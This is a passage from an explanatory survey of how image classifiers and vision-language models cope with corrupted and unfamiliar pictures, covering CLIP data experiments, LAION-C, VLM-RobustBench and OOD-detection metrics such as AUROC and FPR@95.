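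In a second experiment, Fang and colleagues kept CLIP's kind of data but removed nearly all the language. They used YFCC-15M, a set of 14.8 million captioned Flickr pictures. They took a network that had learned from the pictures alone, by matching altered copies of the same picture, and trained it as an ordinary classifier on the 11% of pictures whose captions contained exactly one ImageNet class name. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets. A CLIP model trained on all the pictures and captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%. The two had similar effective robustness, and both had more than models trained on ImageNet.

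The evidence did not support the remaining explanations either. Fang and colleagues tried more than a hundred ways of wording the class descriptions. Some raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy, and mixing random guesses into the predictions had the same effect. Models trained on ImageNet with three other contrastive methods showed little or no effective robustness.

They concluded that the training distribution is almost entirely responsible. Flickr can't explain the whole difference between the datasets, because it also supplied much of ImageNet. ImageNet's makers selected pictures for particular classes, which may have left out much of the variety that YFCC-15M retains. However, the models in these experiments were much weaker than OpenAI's. "Training distribution" also covers both of the original explanations: varied pictures could teach a network more general features,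 or they could simply include sketches and odd viewpoints like those in the tests.

### Removing similar pictures, then a whole style

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested the second possibility in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* by removing pictures from the training data and retraining CLIP. Their training data came from LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million picture-text pairs from the web. Removing repeated and very similar pictures halved its size with little loss of accuracy, which made it practical to train many models.

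Their first results seemed to show that exposure to similar pictures in training helped. They measured the similarity of two pictures by comparing the pictures' CLIP embeddings, on a scale where 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction. The model labelled 35% of the test sketches correctly when the closest training picture had a similarity of 0.38, but 69% when the training set contained a near-copy. This doesn't prove that the near-copies helped, because people may draw and post easily recognised objects more often.

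The retraining experiment provides better evidence. For each picture t in a test set, Mayilvahanan and colleagues found the closest picture in ImageNet's training set and noted its similarity, s*(t). They then removed every web picture x for which

s(t, x) > s*(t)

After this, no picture in the web collection was closer to a given test picture than the closest one in ImageNet. The researchers had also added ImageNet's training pictures to the collection, so each test picture's closest match was equally close in both.

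For the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch, the rule removed 8.3 million of 201 million pictures, and accuracy fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. A model trained only on ImageNet, with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, would be expected to score about 14%. The removed pictures explain about 5 points of the 36-point advantage over such a model. On ImageNet-R, accuracy fell from 72.9% to 69.5%. For ObjectNet, ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-A, the rule removed fewer than 300,000 pictures each time and changed accuracy by less than half a point.

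But the rule removed only the sketches closest to the test pictures. Many others remained, including sketches of other objects. Mayilvahanan and colleagues pointed out that CLIP might recognise a sketch of a dog by combining what it learned from sketches of cats and photographs of dogs.

In the follow-up, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) removed the whole style. They labelled 19,000 web pictures as natural, rendition or ambiguous, mainly by texture. Photographs and other pictures with fine, realistic texture counted as natural, while drawings, paintings and graphics with flat or simplified texture counted as renditions. Classifiers trained on these labels then sorted the reduced web collection.

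The team set the threshold for accepting a label so that 98% of accepted labels were correct on their validation pictures. At least 7.9% of the collection were renditions, as were at least 6.4% of the pictures left after the 2023 removals. So the 2023 experiment had tested the effect of close matches, but not of the style.

The team then trained CLIP from scratch on three sets of 57 million pictures. They also removed misplaced pictures from the test sets, since some "rendition" tests contained photographs. The table gives average accuracy on the cleaned tests.

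| Training pictures | Accuracy on natural pictures (%) | Accuracy on renditions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural pictures only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Random sample of the web collection | 37.0 | 39.6 |
| Natural pictures, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |

CLIP trained without renditions was less than half as accurate on renditions, but slightly more accurate on natural pictures. The drop in accuracy on renditions was similar for training sets of 4 million to 57 million pictures. The last row is a control, because the strict threshold had also excluded large numbers of ambiguous pictures, such as collages. Adding back clear renditions was enough to restore the accuracy, so the missing ambiguous pictures can't be the main cause of the drop.

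The presence of the style in the training data therefore matters far more than the presence of close copies of the test pictures. This resembles Mintun and colleagues' finding that augmentation with a broadly similar alteration was enough to protect a network against a corruption.

Even for renditions, exposure is only part of the explanation. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that a model with more natural pictures in its training set needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on them. The model trained only on natural pictures also matched the effective robustness of ordinary CLIP on ObjectNet, ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-A. That result is harder to interpret, because those test sets consist of photographs, and the 57 million natural training pictures probably include many odd angles and cluttered rooms.

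They expect the finding to hold for larger training sets and other kinds of shift. It plausibly applies to blur and noise too, but neither removal experiment took blurred or noisy pictures out of the training data. Some corruptions would be difficult to remove. Most photographs on the web are JPEG files, for instance, so a training set without compressed images would have to leave most of them out.

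### Six distortions meant to be new

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue that ImageNet-C is no longer out-of-distribution for models trained on web data. Their benchmark, *LAION-C*, changes the test rather than the training data, replacing ImageNet-C's corruptions with six artificial ones.

| Distortion | What it does to the picture |
|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with part of another photograph that has a similar average colour |
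| Glitched | Shifts rectangular regions sideways and pulls the colour channels apart |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the picture as short, bent vertical strokes |
| Geometric shapes | Covers it with 150 to 1,000 squares, circles, stars and other shapes |
| Stickers | Pastes 100 to 1,200 small patches of other photographs over it |
| Luminance checkerboard | Makes alternate squares of a 14-by-14 grid lighter and darker |

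The photographs come from ImageNet's validation set. Li and colleagues merged 285 ImageNet classes into 16 broad ones, such as bird, boat, chair and tool, because people can't reliably choose from hundreds of labels in an experiment. They checked the pictures by hand and kept 273 per class. Each picture appears with six distortions at five intensities, which makes 131,040 test images. Random guessing would be right about 6% of the time.

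The LAION-C paper tests 58 models, from older networks trained only on ImageNet to large ones trained on web data. A LAION-C score is the average accuracy over all distortions and intensities, so higher is better, unlike mCE.

### Are the distortions really unfamiliar?

Li and colleagues give three arguments that LAION-C is further from web data than ImageNet-C. For the first, they searched LAION-400M for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related terms, and easily found pictures with similar noise, blur, weather and digital defects. This is good evidence that the training data of web-trained models includes such images, though it doesn't show how common they are.

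It is weaker evidence about the new distortions, because images similar to a few of them also appear on the web. Photomosaics and glitch art are established styles, and the code for the glitched pictures draws on a public tool for making them. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model among those tested, described one of the test pictures as a mosaic or collage, so it had presumably learned about such pictures. The overlapping strokes and checkerboards seem less likely to have close counterparts on the web.

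Modern models do well on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C, with scores close together, but they score lower and differ more on LAION-C. Li and colleagues take this as further evidence that LAION-C is probably the less familiar test. But a distortion can also make a picture difficult by hiding the object. At the highest intensity, the stickers cover about 92% of the object and the geometric shapes about 93%, and familiarity with these distortions would not reveal the hidden parts.

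LAION-C is also hard partly by design. Li and colleagues dropped simpler distortions that models handled well in early tests, then set the highest intensity of each remaining one so that either people or a ViT-B, a medium-sized vision transformer, would do no better than guessing. However, a larger transformer based on OpenAI's CLIP scored 98.6% on the checkerboard distortion, so judging familiarity by difficulty would mean treating this artificial pattern as familiar.

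The remaining argument measures how far apart the collections are in a network's features. Li and colleagues used the Fréchet inception distance, or FID,

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr( Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½ )

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the average features of the two collections, Σ₁ and Σ₂ describe how the features vary together, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The FID is zero when the averages and the patterns of variation match. With features from a CLIP model, the distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C.

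This comparison is more direct than difficulty because it doesn't depend on how well anyone classifies the pictures. However, the FID compares whole collections, and a model may need only a few similar examples. If one picture in 10,000 were a photomosaic, a collection of 400 million would contain 40,000 of them, but they would hardly affect its average features. The closest-match distance that Mintun and colleagues used for augmentations avoids this problem, and a similar measure from each distorted picture to its nearest neighbours in LAION would be a better test. The FID figures would also be easier to interpret alongside the FID for the same photographs without distortion, since ImageNet pictures may already differ from the web average.

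These arguments make it likely that LAION-C is less familiar than ImageNet-C to web-trained models, but they don't establish that any of its six distortions is completely new.

### Can a model learn to solve it?

Training a model on the distortions helps to show whether it fails because they are unfamiliar or because they remove information it needs. If the model improves greatly after seeing examples, the distorted images must still have contained information that it had not learned to use. Li and colleagues took a ViT-H, a very large transformer first trained on about two billion web images, and trained it further on more than 336,000 ImageNet training images with the LAION-C distortions.

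| Accuracy (%) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2 | 80.6 |
| Vertical lines | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Glitched | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 88.2 | 97.8 |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4 | 89.8 |
| Stickers | 24.6 | 67.4 |
| No distortion | 99.8 | 99.2 |

The benchmark as a whole is clearly solvable. Accuracy on vertical lines at the highest intensity rose from 19.4% to 90.0%, so nearly all of the original difficulty came from the pictures' unfamiliar form rather than missing information. Accuracy on the mosaic at the highest intensity rose from 14.7% to only 47.7%, which suggests that many of those pictures have lost too much information.

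The table's figures for stickers and geometric shapes are less certain, because they don't match the results Li and colleagues also publish for each intensity. For stickers, those results average about 45% before the extra training and 61% after it, compared with 24.6% and 67.4% in the table. For geometric shapes, they average about 12% before training, compared with 64.4% in the table. The improvement on geometric shapes is large either way, but the gain on stickers could be 43 points or 16. In the per-intensity results, accuracy on the most heavily stickered pictures reached only 14.3% even after training.

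The specially trained model's accuracy is better treated as a minimum for what is possible, since better training might raise it. Li and colleagues describe it as an upper limit for normal models, but one normal model has already passed it on the checkerboard, where the transformer based on OpenAI's CLIP scored 98.6% against the specially trained model's 97.8%. A correct answer also doesn't prove that the object was recognisable, because the trained model may use cues that people wouldn't, such as the remaining background.

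### The best people and the best models

For comparison, 19 students with normal or corrected vision classified distorted pictures in a darkened room. Each picture appeared for 2.5 seconds, and the student then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. Each student completed 600 trials, 300 with each of two distortions, for a total of 11,400. The practice pictures used different distortions so that nobody could learn the test ones beforehand.

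The table gives accuracy averaged over the five intensities. EVA-G and EVA02-L, both large transformers, had the best overall scores of the models listed in the paper. The column for the best people uses the highest scorer on each distortion, so it combines results from several students.

| Accuracy (%) | EVA-G | EVA02-L | ResNet-50 | Best people | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 48.8 | 53.6 | 28.0 | 58.0 | 50.8 |
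| Vertical lines | 53.6 | 58.2 | 18.8 | 55.3 | 43.6 |
| Glitched | 70.8 | 78.2 | 20.8 | 78.7 | 71.0 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 97.2 | 93.6 | 23.4 | 63.4 | 53.1 |
| Geometric shapes | 81.0 | 76.4 | 21.2 | 40.4 | 34.3 |
| Stickers | 53.4 | 40.6 | 7.0 | 35.7 | 29.1 |
| Average of all six | 67.5 | 66.8 | 19.9 | 55.2 | 47.0 |

The best students beat both EVA models on the mosaic and narrowly on glitched pictures. EVA02-L was slightly ahead on vertical lines, and both models were far ahead on the checkerboard and the shapes. On stickers, EVA-G led by about 18 points and EVA02-L by about 5. Without the shapes and stickers scores, which are in doubt, EVA02-L averages 70.9% and the best students 63.9%, but all of that lead comes from the checkerboard. On the mosaic, glitched pictures and vertical lines, the best models and the best students are about level.

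The students and the models each had advantages in this comparison. The students could get used to a distortion over 300 pictures, while the models' weights stayed fixed. But the students had only a few seconds per picture, and the models had already been trained on more than a million ImageNet photographs. A model that has learned which backgrounds usually go with boats or birds can make a good guess even when stickers cover nearly all of the object.

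Li and colleagues take the results as a sign that the best models have become better at handling unexpected pictures, not just corruptions they have already seen. This is a good argument against explaining every gain by exposure, because models that had only memorised blur and noise would probably not rival people on vertical strokes and displaced blocks. The EVA models scored more than three times as high as the ResNet-50, which had trained only on ImageNet.

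A comparison of two ViT-B models also suggests that exposure is not the only cause. One, trained on ImageNet-21K (about 14 million images), scored 47.1% overall. The other, pretrained on about two billion web images, scored 36.4%. The second model divides images into coarser patches, which may partly explain its lower score, but its much larger training set was not enough to make it more robust.

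Training can also expose a model to something like a corruption when the data contains no distorted pictures. The EVA models learned by filling in hidden parts of pictures, and Li and colleagues suggest that this may help with stickers and shapes. BEiT-v2-L learned in a similar way, and its scores fit this idea on stickers (43.8%) but not on shapes (11.8%). Training to fill in hidden patches doesn't explain the results on vertical lines or glitched pictures, so those results are better evidence that the models can deal with something new.

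### The same accuracy with different mistakes

Two observers can have the same accuracy and fail on different pictures. Li and colleagues therefore calculated error consistency,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the share of pictures on which a person and a model are both right or both wrong, and pₑ is the share expected by chance given their accuracies. Suppose a person is right on 60% of pictures and a model on 80%. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both be right on 48% and both wrong on 8%, so pₑ is 56%. If they actually agree on 70%, κ is 0.14 / 0.44, or about 0.32. Zero means no more agreement than chance.

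Li and colleagues report values from about 0 to 0.4 in their text and from 0.15 to 0.45 beside the graph, both similar to the ranges for older models on other pictures. They conclude that models have become more accurate without becoming more like people, and that some of the models' success comes from strategies people don't use.

κ has two limits here. It cannot reach 1 when the accuracies differ. In the example, the person and the model could agree on at most 80% of the pictures, which gives a κ of 0.55. Also, each student saw different pictures, so each picture has only one human answer, and how consistently two people would fail on the same pictures can't be calculated. If people often disagreed about heavily distorted pictures, a κ of 0.4 between a person and a model might not be low. The different results on the checkerboard and the mosaic are therefore clearer evidence of different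 strategies than κ alone.

### Does ImageNet-C still rank models correctly?

A benchmark can still rank models usefully after they have seen its corruptions in training. Li and colleagues compared the rankings on ImageNet-C and LAION-C for 40 models that scored at least 60% on ImageNet-C. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.66. Assuming no ties, this means the two benchmarks agreed on which model was better in 83% of pairs.

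That is more agreement than one would expect if web-trained models owed their ImageNet-C scores entirely to familiar corruptions. But it doesn't show that corruption robustness itself carries over, because a generally better classifier tends to score higher on both benchmarks. Taori and colleagues removed the effect of ordinary accuracy in their study of natural shifts, but Li and colleagues did not. Among the top models, ImageNet accuracy is a poor guide to LAION-C performance. A ConvNeXt model with 87.6% on ImageNet scored 42.3% on LAION-C, while a transformer with 88.3% scored 57.8%.

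Li and colleagues also tested GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, general-purpose models that can answer questions about pictures, on 48,000 of the images. GPT-4o scored 54.1% and Gemini 50.2%, both above the human average and slightly below the best human scores. When either model got a stickered picture wrong, it usually named something shown on the stickers instead of the object behind them. OpenAI and Google have since replaced these 2024 versions.

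## VLM-RobustBench, corruption tests for models that answer questions about images

On LAION-C, GPT-4o and Gemini only had to choose among 16 kinds of object. People usually ask such models more varied questions, such as what a road sign says or which of two buses is nearer. A vision-language model takes a picture and text as input and writes text in reply. In many designs, a vision encoder divides the picture into patches and turns each into a list of numbers. A small network called a projector converts these lists into the form that a language model uses for words, and the language model then processes them together with the question. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, joined an encoder of about 400 million parameters to GLM-5.2, a text-only language model with 743 billion, by training only a projector with 50 million.

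*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families. It altered each picture in 133 ways, using 42 corruptions at three severities each, and seven changes that are either on or off, such as turning the picture upside down. The corruptions include most of those in ImageNet-C, along with rotations, colour shifts, covered areas and watermarks. The multiple-choice questions come from MMBench, which mainly tests visual perception, and MMMU-Pro, which tests expert knowledge in 30 subjects with up to ten options per question.

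VLM-RobustBench used about a fifth of each test to save computation. The paper gives the MMMU-Pro sample as 532 questions, but several of the published accuracies are impossible with 532 questions, and all of them fit 324. The sample was therefore probably 324 questions, which makes each one worth about 0.3 percentage points. The main results cover the nine models that answered directly. The other two models tested are versions of Qwen3-VL that reason at length before answering.

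### The damage depends on the question

The effect of a corruption can depend on the question. A model may still be able to tell that a blurred street photograph was taken in daytime, but not read the shop signs. This issue doesn't arise in ImageNet-C because an image classifier always has the same task. In *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models*, Parikh, Kannan and colleagues (2026) corrupted the images in 11 existing tests. The table gives the accuracy of the seven-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5-VL model on four of these tests at the highest severity.

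| Questions about | Clean (%) | Noise (%) | Blur (%) | Weather (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text in photographs (TextVQA) | 81.8 | 34.1 | 33.9 | 70.9 |
| Charts (ChartQA) | 83.0 | 23.4 | 22.7 | 62.9 |
| Everyday photographs (VQAv2) | 82.2 | 58.8 | 65.7 | 73.3 |
| Expert subjects (MMMU) | 50.4 | 45.5 | 43.7 | 47.1 |

The same noise lowered the model's score by 60 points on charts and by 5 on the expert subjects in MMMU. Many MMMU questions don't need the picture, so the smaller drop doesn't show that the model can interpret noisy diagrams. GLM-5.2, with the projector that Lee and colleagues trained, answered 71.4% of MMMU questions correctly with the pictures and 63.6% without them. Random guessing would have scored 26.4%.

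A model that hardly uses the image can therefore look robust when robustness is measured by the raw drop in accuracy. An ImageNet classifier would get almost nothing right without the image, because it chooses among 1,000 classes.

### Measuring from the text-only baseline

Saxena and colleagues ran every model without pictures as well. They call the difference in accuracy the visual gain,

VG = accuracy with clean pictures − accuracy without pictures

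and express the damage from a corruption as a share of it, the relative corruption error:

RCE = (clean accuracy − corrupted accuracy) / VG × 100%

Suppose a model's accuracy is 60% with clean pictures, 50% with corrupted ones and 40% with none. The clean pictures add 20 points and the corruption removes 10 of them, so the RCE is 50%. Dividing the loss by the clean accuracy would give only a sixth, because the clean accuracy includes the 40 points the model scores without pictures. At an RCE of 100%, the model does no better with corrupted pictures than with none.

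The nine models averaged 88% on MMBench with images and 41% without them. On MMMU-Pro, they averaged 36% with images and 24% without. A five-point loss therefore removes about 11% of the gain from seeing the images on MMBench and about 42% on MMMU-Pro.

The RCE becomes unstable when the visual gain is small. Two corruptions had an RCE above 100% for the smallest Qwen3-VL model on MMMU-Pro, and Saxena and colleagues call them "truly adversarial". The model's visual gain was 7.1 points and the corruptions lowered its score by 7.4, a difference of about one question. The measure also fails if a clean picture lowers the model's score. That happened when Lee and colleagues asked GLM-5.2 to compare the reflectance of surfaces. It scored 28.4% with the pictures and 14.1 points more without them.

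Other studies deal with blind guessing in different ways. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) includes complete removal of the image among its 20 corruptions. *CLEAR* (2026) includes a test whose makers checked that no question could be answered without the picture. Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Parrots*, corrected for a cruder strategy, giving the same answer every time to a given type of question. If that strategy scores b and the model scores a, the adjusted score is

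(a − b) / (1 − b)

The weakest of their ten commercially hosted models got 41.3% of the questions right, but its adjusted score was only 4.8%.

Saxena and colleagues also calculated an mCE as ImageNet-C did, but replaced AlexNet with the model that had the lowest clean accuracy. On MMBench, this mCE mostly reflects clean performance, and every model's score was within about seven points of what clean errors alone would give. The largest Qwen3-VL model, for example, had an mCE of 62.9, and its clean error was 63% of the reference model's. The RCE is more useful for measuring how much error corruption adds.

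### Enlarged, warped and upside-down pictures

The table shows how much some of the alterations cost on MMBench, averaged over the nine models.

| Alteration | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|
| Enlargement ("upsample"), high severity | 30.7 |
| Elastic warping, high severity | 25.3 |
| Zoom blur, high severity | 11.7 |
| Turning the picture upside down | 10.3 |
| Inverting the colours | 10.1 |
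| Shot noise, high severity | 8.5 |
| Glass blur, low severity | 8.1 |
| Mirroring left to right | 6.9 |
| Removing colour | 3.2 |
| Automatic contrast adjustment | 0.0 |

Heavy JPEG compression lowered the scores of the Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 models by less than one point on average, perhaps because compressed pictures are common in web training data. Saxena and colleagues conclude that vision-language models are "semantically strong but spatially fragile". They suggest that warping and resampling disturb the small patches the encoder divides a picture into, while changes in brightness or compression leave the layout of each patch intact.

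The results for warping fit this explanation, but the largest loss may have a simpler cause, cropping. If the program enlarges the picture six times in each direction and then crops it to its original size, only a thirty-sixth of the scene remains, and no encoder could recover the rest. The contrast with noise is also weaker than the slogan implies, since strong shot noise lowered the scores of InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3 by between 12 and 13 points.

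Some alterations can change the correct answer. Mirroring a picture doesn't change which objects are in it, but it reverses the answer to a question about which of two people stands on the left. Inverting the colours changes the answer to a question about the colour of a car. The benchmark keeps the original answers, so it may mark a model wrong for describing the altered picture correctly. This probably explains part of the drop in accuracy from flips and inverted colours, and researchers could measure how much by scoring such questions separately.

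### Does the damage rise with severity?

Mean RCE rose with severity on both benchmarks. On MMBench it was 1.6% at low severity, 4.0% at medium and 9.7% at high. On MMMU-Pro the figures were 2.7%, 6.3% and 13.0%.

Losses from individual corruptions did not always grow with severity. Saxena and colleagues counted a violation whenever a model lost more accuracy at one severity than at the next one up. They found violations in 30% of the combinations of model and corruption on MMBench and 56% on MMMU-Pro. They argue that these reflect real behaviour, because fixed random seeds make every result repeatable. However, a repeatable result can still depend on which questions were in the sample. Nearly three-quarters of the low-severity losses on MMMU-Pro were at most one point, or about three questions, so swapping a few questions could reverse the order. If a corruption had no effect and the three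 scores differed only by chance, they would produce a violation five times out of six.

Glass blur is a more convincing exception because the same pattern appears in different model families. The Qwen3-VL models lost 7.0 points at low severity, 5.6 at medium and 4.1 at high, and the InternVL3.5 models lost 9.8, 8.3 and 7.1. Glass blur shuffles neighbouring pixels and smooths the picture. The benchmark's listed settings change only the amount of smoothing between levels, and extra smoothing may hide the shuffled pixels, which would make the setting labelled "low" the harshest for these models.

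Saxena and colleagues also point out that mild glass blur does more harm than most other corruptions do at their highest severity. This is a useful warning for engineers who test only images that look badly damaged to people. It is weaker evidence of a paradox, because the benchmark's design doesn't make "low" glass blur comparable to "high" compression. ImageNet-C's severity levels have the same problem.

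### What model size explains

The table gives the mean RCE over all 133 alterations. A negative value means that the altered pictures slightly improved accuracy on average.

| Model (billions of parameters) | Mean RCE on MMBench (%) | Mean RCE on MMMU-Pro (%) | Visual gain on MMMU-Pro (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL (4) | 3.9 | −6.8 | 7.1 |
| Qwen3-VL (8) | 5.2 | 4.7 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3-VL (30) | 3.5 | 12.1 | 17.0 |
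| InternVL3.5 (4) | 7.7 | 11.6 | 12.3 |
| InternVL3.5 (8) | 6.5 | 16.5 | 14.2 |
| InternVL3.5 (14) | 6.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Molmo2 (4) | 5.5 | 4.9 | 12.0 |
| Molmo2 (8) | 4.4 | 1.0 | 7.4 |
| Gemma 3 (12) | 6.4 | 24.2 | 10.8 |

Model size predicts robustness poorly across families. On MMBench, the smallest Qwen3-VL lost a smaller share of its visual gain than the 14-billion-parameter InternVL3.5. Within the InternVL3.5 and Molmo2 families, larger models did somewhat better on MMBench. Qwen3-VL shows the opposite trend on MMMU-Pro, where larger models gained more from the images but lost a larger share of that gain. This trend depends heavily on the smallest model's loss of −6.8%, which corresponds to fewer than two extra correct answers.

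The paper tests only one to three sizes per model family, too few to support its broader claim that robustness "is not a function of parameter count". The largest Qwen3-VL model also uses only 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared two models further apart in size, one with half a billion parameters and a compressed one with seven billion. Both lost three points to blur, but on only 100 pictures, too few to show that size makes no difference.

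Longer reasoning improved accuracy on unaltered images, but almost all of the gain disappeared on the most strongly enlarged ones. On unaltered MMMU-Pro images, the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL scored 35.2% when it answered directly, and its reasoning version scored 50.0%. On the most strongly enlarged images, they scored about 26% and 27%. The reasoning version apparently needed detail that the enlargement had removed.

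Changes in training can improve accuracy on corrupted images, though some of the improvement also appears on clean ones. Parikh and colleagues corrupted the patch representations inside a model during training and taught it to recover the clean ones. Averaged over the ten of their tests scored in percentages, this raised Qwen-2.5-VL's accuracy by 2.9 points under severe noise and by 1.8 points on clean images. Well over half of the gain under noise therefore didn't depend on the images being corrupted.

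### Right answers with less support

Accuracy can stay the same while a model becomes less reliable. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, examined the probabilities that 13 models gave to each answer option, under 19 corruptions at five severities. One of their measures is the gap

|c − p|

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and p is the probability of the option the model chose. Suppose a model picks the right option with a probability of 0.9 on a clean picture and 0.4 on a foggy one. Its accuracy hasn't changed, but the gap has grown from 0.1 to 0.6. Sui and colleagues found that mild corruption sometimes raised accuracy while making the probabilities a worse guide to it.

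VLM-RobustBench deals with blind guessing by selecting questions instead of subtracting a baseline. It keeps 849 of 4,000 questions, favouring those on which corruption changed the answers of three small models and those that added variety. This makes differences between models easier to see. But as with ImageNet-A's filtered photographs, the losses on these questions don't estimate the losses on ordinary ones.

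### Tests of larger and newer models

The models in VLM-RobustBench have at most 30 billion parameters. Lee and colleagues tested GLM-5.3, a successor to GLM-5.2, with the same kind of projector. It scored 62.9% on MMMU-Pro with clean pictures and 41.9% without pictures, a visual gain of 21 points. Gaussian noise at VLM-RobustBench's highest level did not clearly lower the score, and neither did brightening the pictures by half or removing their colour.

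They then tried eight settings on 180 questions to find levels that did reduce accuracy. They retested the two worst on the other 1,550 questions so that luck in the selection would not inflate the losses. Noise with a standard deviation equal to the full brightness range reduced accuracy by 21.4 points, and twelvefold brightening reduced it by 17.5. Relative to the visual gain on the full test, these losses are RCEs of about 102% and 83%. Under the heaviest noise, the pictures gave the model roughly no benefit, although it still answered about two-fifths of the questions correctly.

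Jawaid and colleagues tested ten hosted models on computer-generated scenes about geometry and physics, with Gaussian noise as the only corruption. At the highest noise level, Claude Opus 5 lost the most, falling from 62.4% to 56.2%. Grok 4.6 lost 2.4 points, GPT-5.6 Sol about one, and Gemini 3.8 Flash 0.1. They didn't test GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4. A small loss to noise is also weak evidence of a small loss to other corruptions. On MMBench, the Qwen3-VL models lost 5 points to strong shot noise but 25 to strong warping.

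## Images of classes the model was never taught

Every image in ImageNet-C shows something from ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so a correct label is always available. The mCE depends only on which class a classifier ranks highest, not on the probability it assigns to that class. A classifier could therefore get a perfect score and still assign 100% probability to every label it chooses, even for objects outside the 1,000 classes.

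Suppose two versions of the road-vehicle classifier choose the same label for every picture. Version A always gives its choice a probability of 100%. Version B gives its choice a low probability for most objects it hasn't learned to classify. The car's software accepts a label only if its probability is at least 50%, and otherwise raises a warning.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| mCE | 60 | 60 |
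| Auto-rickshaws accepted as a known vehicle | 100% | 5% |
| Auto-rickshaws that trigger a warning | 0% | 95% |

No score based on labels alone could tell these versions apart.

### Scoring a warning

In open-set recognition, a classifier has to label pictures of known classes and indicate when a picture shows none of them. Researchers often call this task "OOD detection" as well. *Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2021) uses "OOD detection" for any kind of distribution shift and reserves "open-set recognition" for new classes.

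A detector gives each picture a score and compares it with a threshold. The standard score is the maximum softmax probability, or MSP, which is the probability of the top class. The network first calculates a number z(c), called a logit, for each class c, and then converts the logits into probabilities:

p(c) = exp(z(c)) / Σ exp(z(k))

where the sum runs over all classes k. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. With two classes, logits of 10 and 8 give the top class a probability of 88%, and so do logits of 2 and 0. Some detectors therefore use the largest logit itself, which is 10 in one case and 2 in the other.

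Suppose the vehicle classifier receives 10 pictures of known vehicles and 20 of auto-rickshaws. The detector's score for each picture is 1 minus the classifier's top probability, so a higher score means a less familiar picture.

| Score | Known vehicles | Auto-rickshaws |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.35 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.45 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 0 | 6 |
| 0.65 | 1 | 0 |
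| 0.75 | 0 | 10 |

The AUROC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random unknown picture has a higher score than a random known one. The auto-rickshaw has the higher score in 184 of the 200 such pairs here, so the AUROC is 92%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The false-positive rate at 95% true positives (FPR@95) is the share of known pictures that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the unknown ones. The detector must use a threshold of 0.35 to catch 19 of the 20 auto-rickshaws. Two of the ten known vehicles also reach that score, so the FPR@95 is 20%.

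Neither figure depends on how common unknown objects are. If one vehicle in 100 were an auto-rickshaw, this detector would raise about 208 warnings per 1,000 vehicles, and 198 of them would be false. A detector with an AUROC of 92% can therefore raise so many false warnings that a driver would soon ignore them.

### Unknown objects from ImageNet and elsewhere

*Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) introduced ImageNet-O, a set of 2,000 pictures from classes in a larger ImageNet collection that are missing from the standard 1,000. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) explains that the set includes only pictures that a ResNet-50 confidently assigned to one of the standard classes. Because of this filtering, ImageNet-O, like ImageNet-A, can't be used to estimate how common such mistakes are. Some of its pictures may also belong to the standard classes. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023)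 point out in *ImageNet-OOD* that it includes "pastry dough", although "dough" is a standard class.

*OpenOOD v1.5* compares nearly 40 detection methods on larger sets. For ImageNet, it groups the unknown pictures by how hard detectors found them. The harder group, near-OOD, has 49,000 pictures from 980 other ImageNet classes and 5,879 that researchers selected by hand. The easier group, far-OOD, includes textures and photographs of plants and animals. The table gives the AUROC of five detectors applied to the same ResNet-50.

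| Detector | Near-OOD (%) | Far-OOD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| Largest logit | 76.5 | 89.6 |
| Nearest neighbours | 71.1 | 90.2 |
| ReAct | 77.4 | 93.7 |
| ASH | 78.2 | 95.7 |

The nearest-neighbour method measures how far a picture's features are from those of the training pictures. ReAct limits unusually large values inside the network, and ASH removes most of the smaller ones. No method was best on every dataset. ASH beats MSP by more than 10 points on the easier pictures but by only about two on the harder ones, and it does much worse than MSP on CIFAR-10, with a near-OOD AUROC of 75% against 88%.

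Some of the large gains may come from differences between photo collections. Yang and colleagues built ImageNet-OOD to reduce those differences. It has 31,807 pictures in 637 classes, all from the wider ImageNet collection. They left out living things, whose categories overlap, and pairs of classes that people can't reliably distinguish, such as violin and viola.

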